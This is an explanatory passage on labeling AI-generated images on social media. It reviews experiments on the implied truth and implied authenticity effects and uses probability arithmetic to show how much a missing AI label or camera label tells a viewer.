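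The second experiment tested this reasoning. In 2019 Pennycook and colleagues showed 1,568 people 16 true and 16 false headlines, told them that fact-checkers had examined 75 percent of the headlines, and asked which they would consider sharing. One group saw a red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of the false headlines. Of the 20 headlines without a stamp, 16 were true, so an unstamped headline had an 80 percent chance of being true, compared with 50 percent when there were no stamps.

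A third group also saw a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the true headlines. Only four true and four false headlines remained unstamped, so the chance was back to 50 percent and the missing stamp was no longer evidence of anything. This table gives the share of headlines that people would consider sharing:

| Headlines | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
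| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

With only "FALSE" stamps, people became more willing to share unstamped headlines, including false ones. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed this effect. People's own explanations fit the theory. When there were only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3 percent said fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 16.0 percent when there were both kinds.

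The remedy also made people less willing to share true headlines that had no stamp. By the reasoning above, the missing stamp should have made no difference. Pennycook and colleagues suspect that people also consider things other than accuracy when they share, such as how their friends would react.

Warnings can increase the average spread of false headlines if fact-checkers reach too few of them. In the sharing experiment, stamping some false headlines reduced sharing of those headlines by 13.7 percentage points and increased sharing of unstamped false headlines by 6.4 points. These effects cancel out when fact-checkers stamp about 32 percent of false headlines (6.4 / (6.4 + 13.7)). The same calculation with the accuracy ratings from the first experiment gives about 21 percent.

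### The chance that an unlabeled post is AI-generated

A missing AI label is evidence too, and its strength can be calculated. The chance that an unlabeled post is AI-generated is

π × (1 − TPR) / (π × (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR)),

where π is again the AI share of all posts, TPR the share of AI posts labeled, and FPR the share of real posts labeled by mistake. The first product counts the AI posts that the platform missed, and the second counts the real posts that it correctly left alone.

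If 300 of 1,000 posts are AI-generated and the platform labels 30 percent of them, 210 remain unlabeled. If it also labels 1 percent of the 700 real posts by mistake, 693 of those remain unlabeled. An unlabeled post then has a 23 percent chance of being AI-generated (210 of 903), compared with 30 percent before the platform introduced labels, so a missing label should reassure a viewer only slightly.

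A viewer who assumes that the platform labels 90 percent of AI posts would put the chance that an unlabeled post is AI-generated at 4 percent. This viewer is right to treat the missing label as evidence, but overestimates how many AI posts the platform labels, and so underestimates the chance by a factor of more than five.

Labeling real photographs by mistake barely changes the chance that an unlabeled post is AI-generated. If the platform mislabeled 10 percent of real posts instead of 1 percent, that chance would rise from 23 to 25 percent, because fewer real posts would be left unlabeled. These mistakes still matter a great deal to the people who took the photographs.

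### How much AI content platforms label

Independent audits suggest that platforms label far less than 90 percent of AI-generated content. Indicator's first audit found that about a third was labeled overall, and that the best platform, Pinterest, labeled only 55 percent. Indicator reported that four of the five platforms, all but Instagram, had improved by March 2026.

Coverage also depends on which tool made the content. IPTC noted that in the March test, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled every image and video made with OpenAI's models. Indicator used only generators that can add markers, so platforms probably catch a smaller share of deliberate fakes.

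Creators can increase the share of AI content that is labeled by declaring their AI use. For a month, the research group AI Forensics followed 354 TikTok accounts that mass-produce AI content, and counted more than 43,000 posts with 4.5 billion views. In *Prompt, Upload, Repeat*, the group reports that 55 percent of the AI content had no label. TikTok itself had labeled less than 1.38 percent, so nearly all the labels came from the creators, only 10 percent of whom used them consistently. The group chose these accounts because they automate their posting, so the figures don't describe TikTok as a whole.

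Platforms tend to publish the number of items they have labeled rather than the share of AI-generated content that number represents. Search Engine Journal reported that TikTok had labeled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November, but that number means little without the number of AI videos it had not labeled.

The other quantity in the formula, the share of posts that are AI-generated, is just as uncertain. Kapwing, which sells video-editing tools, opened new accounts and counted "AI slop" (mass-produced AI content) among the first 500 videos each platform recommended. It found 294 on TikTok (59 percent) and 104 on YouTube Shorts (21 percent). The test was small, with one new account on each platform, and recommendations change as an app learns what someone watches. Kapwing's staff also judged the TikTok videos by eye.

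This table shows the chance that an unlabeled post is AI-generated for these shares and two others, assuming the platform wrongly labels 1 percent of real posts.

| AI share of posts | 30% of AI posts labeled | 55% labeled | 90% labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 21% (Kapwing's YouTube test) | 16% | 11% | 3% |
| 30% | 23% | 16% | 4% |
| 59% (Kapwing's TikTok test) | 50% | 40% | 13% |

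If the 45 percent labeling rate that AI Forensics found applied to the feed Kapwing saw on TikTok, an unlabeled video there would have about a 44 percent chance of being AI-generated. A viewer who took the missing label as a sign that the video was real would do only slightly better than guessing at random. In a community where few people post AI content, an unlabeled picture is probably real, but mostly because nearly all pictures there are real.

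### What people conclude from a missing AI label

The calculation shows what viewers should conclude. Four groups of researchers have tested what people actually do. All four found that labels change how people see the labeled images, but they disagree about the unlabeled ones.

The largest test, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, consists of two survey experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labels made AI-generated images seem less authentic, as intended. They also made people less likely to believe the posts or want to share them, even when the claims were true. When only some of the AI content had labels, people rated the unlabeled content as more authentic.

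Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) measured these changes in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*. In April 2025 they showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, mostly on politics. Six had real news photographs, and six had images that fact-checkers at the German news agency dpa had identified as generated or altered by AI. One group saw no labels. Two other groups saw labels on three randomly chosen AI images, which read "AI-generated" in one group and "Misleading" in the other. Participants said whether the event in each picture had really happened.

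Both labels lowered the ratings of AI images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 0.27 standard deviations. Ratings of unlabeled images rose by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much. The two labels worked equally well, which suggests that people reacted to the presence of a warning and paid little attention to its wording.

Belief in unlabeled real photographs rose by 0.024, and people were right to believe those pictures more. Belief in unlabeled AI images rose by 0.011, which could be chance, and the experiment was too small to establish that the two figures differ. If real photographs do gain more, labels help photographers whose pictures stay unlabeled, while a photographer whose picture is falsely labeled loses credibility as other people's pictures gain it.

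A label lowers belief in an AI image by about 0.092, and the absence of a label raises it by 0.011. By the same break-even calculation used for the headline experiments, labels reduce average belief in AI images if they reach more than about 11 percent of them. Indicator's audits found labels on roughly three times that share. In AI Forensics' study, TikTok's own labels fell well below the threshold, but creators' declarations brought the total above it. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the increase in belief in unlabeled images probably depends on how many AI images people think the platform labels.

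Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found almost no overall change for unlabeled AI images. They think two opposite reactions canceled out. Labels on some images led people to infer that an unlabeled image was more likely to be human-made, but also reminded them that AI images were around, which made them more suspicious of everything.

Their result conflicts less with the German experiment than it seems to, since that experiment also found no clear change for unlabeled AI images. Research on false news has found a similar suspicion. *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Hoes and others in which three methods of fighting misinformation reduced belief in it but also made people more suspicious of authentic information.

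The two experiments differ more on how a label affects the labeled image. Sanderson and colleagues found that labels, even false ones, made people think humans had less of a part in creating an image. Yet the labels did not change whether people thought the images were truthful or whether they intended to engage with them. Viewers of a mislabeled real photograph might therefore give the photographer less credit but still believe what it shows.

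### False captions on real photographs

Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested the implied truth effect in the same survey of 1,354 people in which they put false labels on real photographs. They asked participants whether the claim in each post was true, so the answers reflected any tendency to believe a post because its picture seemed real. They had told the participants who saw labels that the platform used a system for flagging AI images.

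People who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims that came with unlabeled real photographs. Fact-checkers constantly see posts like these, such as a real picture taken out of context. Labels had no detectable effect on belief in true claims with real photographs.

Overall, labels made participants slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the decline was barely statistically significant. Participants who saw labels accepted 41 percent of the true claims, compared with 43 percent for those who saw none. Both groups accepted 28 percent of the false claims, because labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images but increased belief in false claims with real photographs, and the two effects offset each other.

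The researchers offer two explanations for the rise in belief. People may have treated the AI label as a misinformation warning, and so taken a missing label as a sign that the claim had passed a check. Or the labels may have distracted people from ordinary deception by making them look out for AI. Explaining that a missing label doesn't guarantee truth might correct the misunderstanding, but it would do little about the distraction.

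People in the group that saw incorrect labels, where a third of the AI images had none, believed more of the claims that came with AI images than people in the group with complete labeling. Höltervennhoff and colleagues see this as evidence that people take a missing label as a sign of truth. But the same result would appear if labels lowered belief only in the posts that carried them, since fewer AI images were labeled in the first group. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare belief in the posts with unlabeled AI images to belief in the same posts in the group that saw no labels.

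The experiments agree more on labeled images than on unlabeled ones:

| Experiment | Labeled AI images | Unlabeled images |
|---|---|---|
| *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* | Seemed less authentic, and people believed even true claims less | Seemed more authentic |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | People doubted more that the event had happened | Slightly more belief in real photographs, no clear change for AI images |
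| Sanderson and colleagues | Seemed less human-made, but no less truthful | Almost no overall change for AI images |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | People believed the claims less, whether true or false | More belief in false claims with real photographs, no change for true ones |

Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Whether a person made an image, whether the event it shows happened, and whether its caption is true are separate questions, and a missing AI label is direct evidence only about the first. If a platform labeled every AI image correctly, the implied authenticity effect would be justified, but the implied truth effect would still be an error because AI labeling doesn't involve checking captions.

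Fact-checkers usually put warnings only on blatantly false stories. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues thought that this might make subtler deceptions, such as heavily slanted accounts of real events, more believable. AI labels leave out even more, since they don't cover false claims made without AI.

### A wider category or a narrower one

A platform can leave less AI content unlabeled by widening the category it labels, for example to include every photograph edited with a generative tool. Whether this makes the unlabeled posts more trustworthy depends on what the edited photographs are like.

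In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posted pictures, AI generated 200 from scratch. Another 100 are real photographs edited with a generative model. In 90 of these the edit was trivial, such as removing a speck, and in 10 it changed what the picture shows, as with the pistol added to the protest. The other 700 involve no AI. The platform detects 60 percent of each kind of AI use and never labels a photograph that involves no AI. The table compares labeling only wholly generated images, labeling every AI edit, and labeling generated images together with serious edits.

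| | Generated only | Generated and serious edits | Every AI edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images labeled | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Seriously altered photographs labeled | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Retouched photographs labeled | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| Posts left unlabeled | 880 | 874 | 820 |
| Chance that an unlabeled post involves AI | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Chance that an unlabeled post is generated or seriously altered | 10.2% | 9.6% | 10.2% |

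The widest category is clearly better for a viewer who wants to know whether anyone used AI at all, but no better than the narrowest for a viewer who wants to avoid fake scenes. It labels six more altered photographs than the narrowest does, and 54 more genuine ones, so the proportion of fakes among the unlabeled posts stays the same. Thirty percent of its labels are on photographs with trivial edits.

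Labeling a group of posts makes the rest more reliable only if that group contains a larger proportion of fakes than the rest. If half of the edited photographs were serious alterations, instead of a tenth, the widest category would reduce the chance in the last row from 15 to 12 percent. No platform has published the real proportion of serious alterations. Photographers' complaints suggest that trivial edits are common, but people who make serious edits have no reason to complain.

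The example also favors the wide category, because it assumes that the platform finds honest and dishonest edits equally often. Deceivers have more reason to remove the marker than photographers who only repaired a speck. If the platform found 80 percent of the trivial edits and 20 percent of the serious ones, the widest category would raise the chance in the last row to 10.9 percent. Unlabeled posts would then be slightly less trustworthy than if the platform had ignored edits.

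The middle column has the best result in the last row and labels no retouched photographs, but somebody has to judge which edits are serious. It also improves only slightly on the narrowest category, because most of the remaining fakes are generated images that the platform missed. If the platform kept the narrowest category but found 80 percent of generated images instead of 60, the chance would drop from 10.2 to 6 percent. Finding more generated images would therefore help viewers far more than including retouched photographs.

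Under the narrowest category, the protest photograph with the added pistol would appear unlabeled among labeled generated images. If labels make unlabeled pictures seem more authentic, the altered photograph would seem more authentic too. The arithmetic doesn't capture this weakness. No published experiment appears to have tested how the width of the category affects belief in unlabeled pictures.

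Some pictures are also hard to classify under any rule. One of the AI images in the German experiment was a photograph of the climate activist Greta Thunberg with the words on her sign changed. Pawelczyk and colleagues point out that this could have been ordinary photo editing, in which case the correct label would be "Misleading" rather than "AI-generated".

Viewers seem to worry more about missing labels than wrong ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked the 897 participants who had seen labels which mistake was worse. 301 chose unlabeled AI images, 156 chose labeled real photographs, and 426 thought both equally bad. This gives some support to applying labels broadly. But most participants thought that even occasional mistakes of either kind would make people lose trust in the labels. Someone who learns that labels often mark photographs in which only a speck was repaired may also stop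 paying attention to them.

### Labeling what a camera captured

The "TRUE" stamps in the headline experiment suggest a way around the trade-off. If platforms also labeled pictures verified as taken by a camera, as Instagram and YouTube have begun to do, people might no longer assume that an unlabeled picture had been checked and found real. Pawelczyk and colleagues recommend that researchers test such a label, for instance "Human-made", alongside AI labels.

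The formula shows what would happen to the unlabeled posts. This table returns to the example in which 30 percent of posts are AI-generated, the platform labels 30 percent of those, and it wrongly labels 1 percent of real ones:

| Real posts with a camera label | Chance that an unlabeled post is AI-generated |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| 5% | 24% |
| 29% | 30% |
| 60% | 43% |
| 90% | 77% |

At 29 percent, the platform labels real and AI-generated posts equally often, so a missing label gives no information and the chance is the same 30 percent as before there were any labels. This is equivalent to the experiment in which fact-checkers stamped three quarters of both the true and the false headlines.

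Camera labels are still far below that level. A label on 5 percent of real posts would hardly change the chance, but it might still correct viewers' expectations by making it clearer that the platform has not verified the unlabeled pictures. The drop from 38.3 to 16.0 percent in the headline experiment supports this, although the researchers had explained the system to participants in advance.

If camera labels became common, the burden would shift to photographers who can't get one. At 90 percent adoption, only 63 of the 273 unlabeled posts in every 1,000 would be real, so viewers would be right to distrust a picture without a label. Those 63 would include film photographs like Pete Souza's, screenshots, and pictures from old phones. Some might be the only images of an important event. People became less willing to share true headlines that had no stamp, which is an early sign of the same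 harm.

A camera label also can't prevent the error that Höltervennhoff and colleagues found with false captions, and it may make it worse. If someone reposts last year's protest footage as today's, "Captured with a camera" would still be accurate, and viewers who confuse authenticity with veracity could take the label as official confirmation of the false date. Signed metadata can include the time of capture, so platforms could reduce this risk by showing the date in the label, where people would see it without tapping.

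Camera labels also have the boundary problem, because a platform has to decide how much editing they allow. A strict rule like YouTube's, combined with a narrow category for AI labels, would leave the photograph of the Galata Tower unlabeled, along with the fakes the platform had missed.
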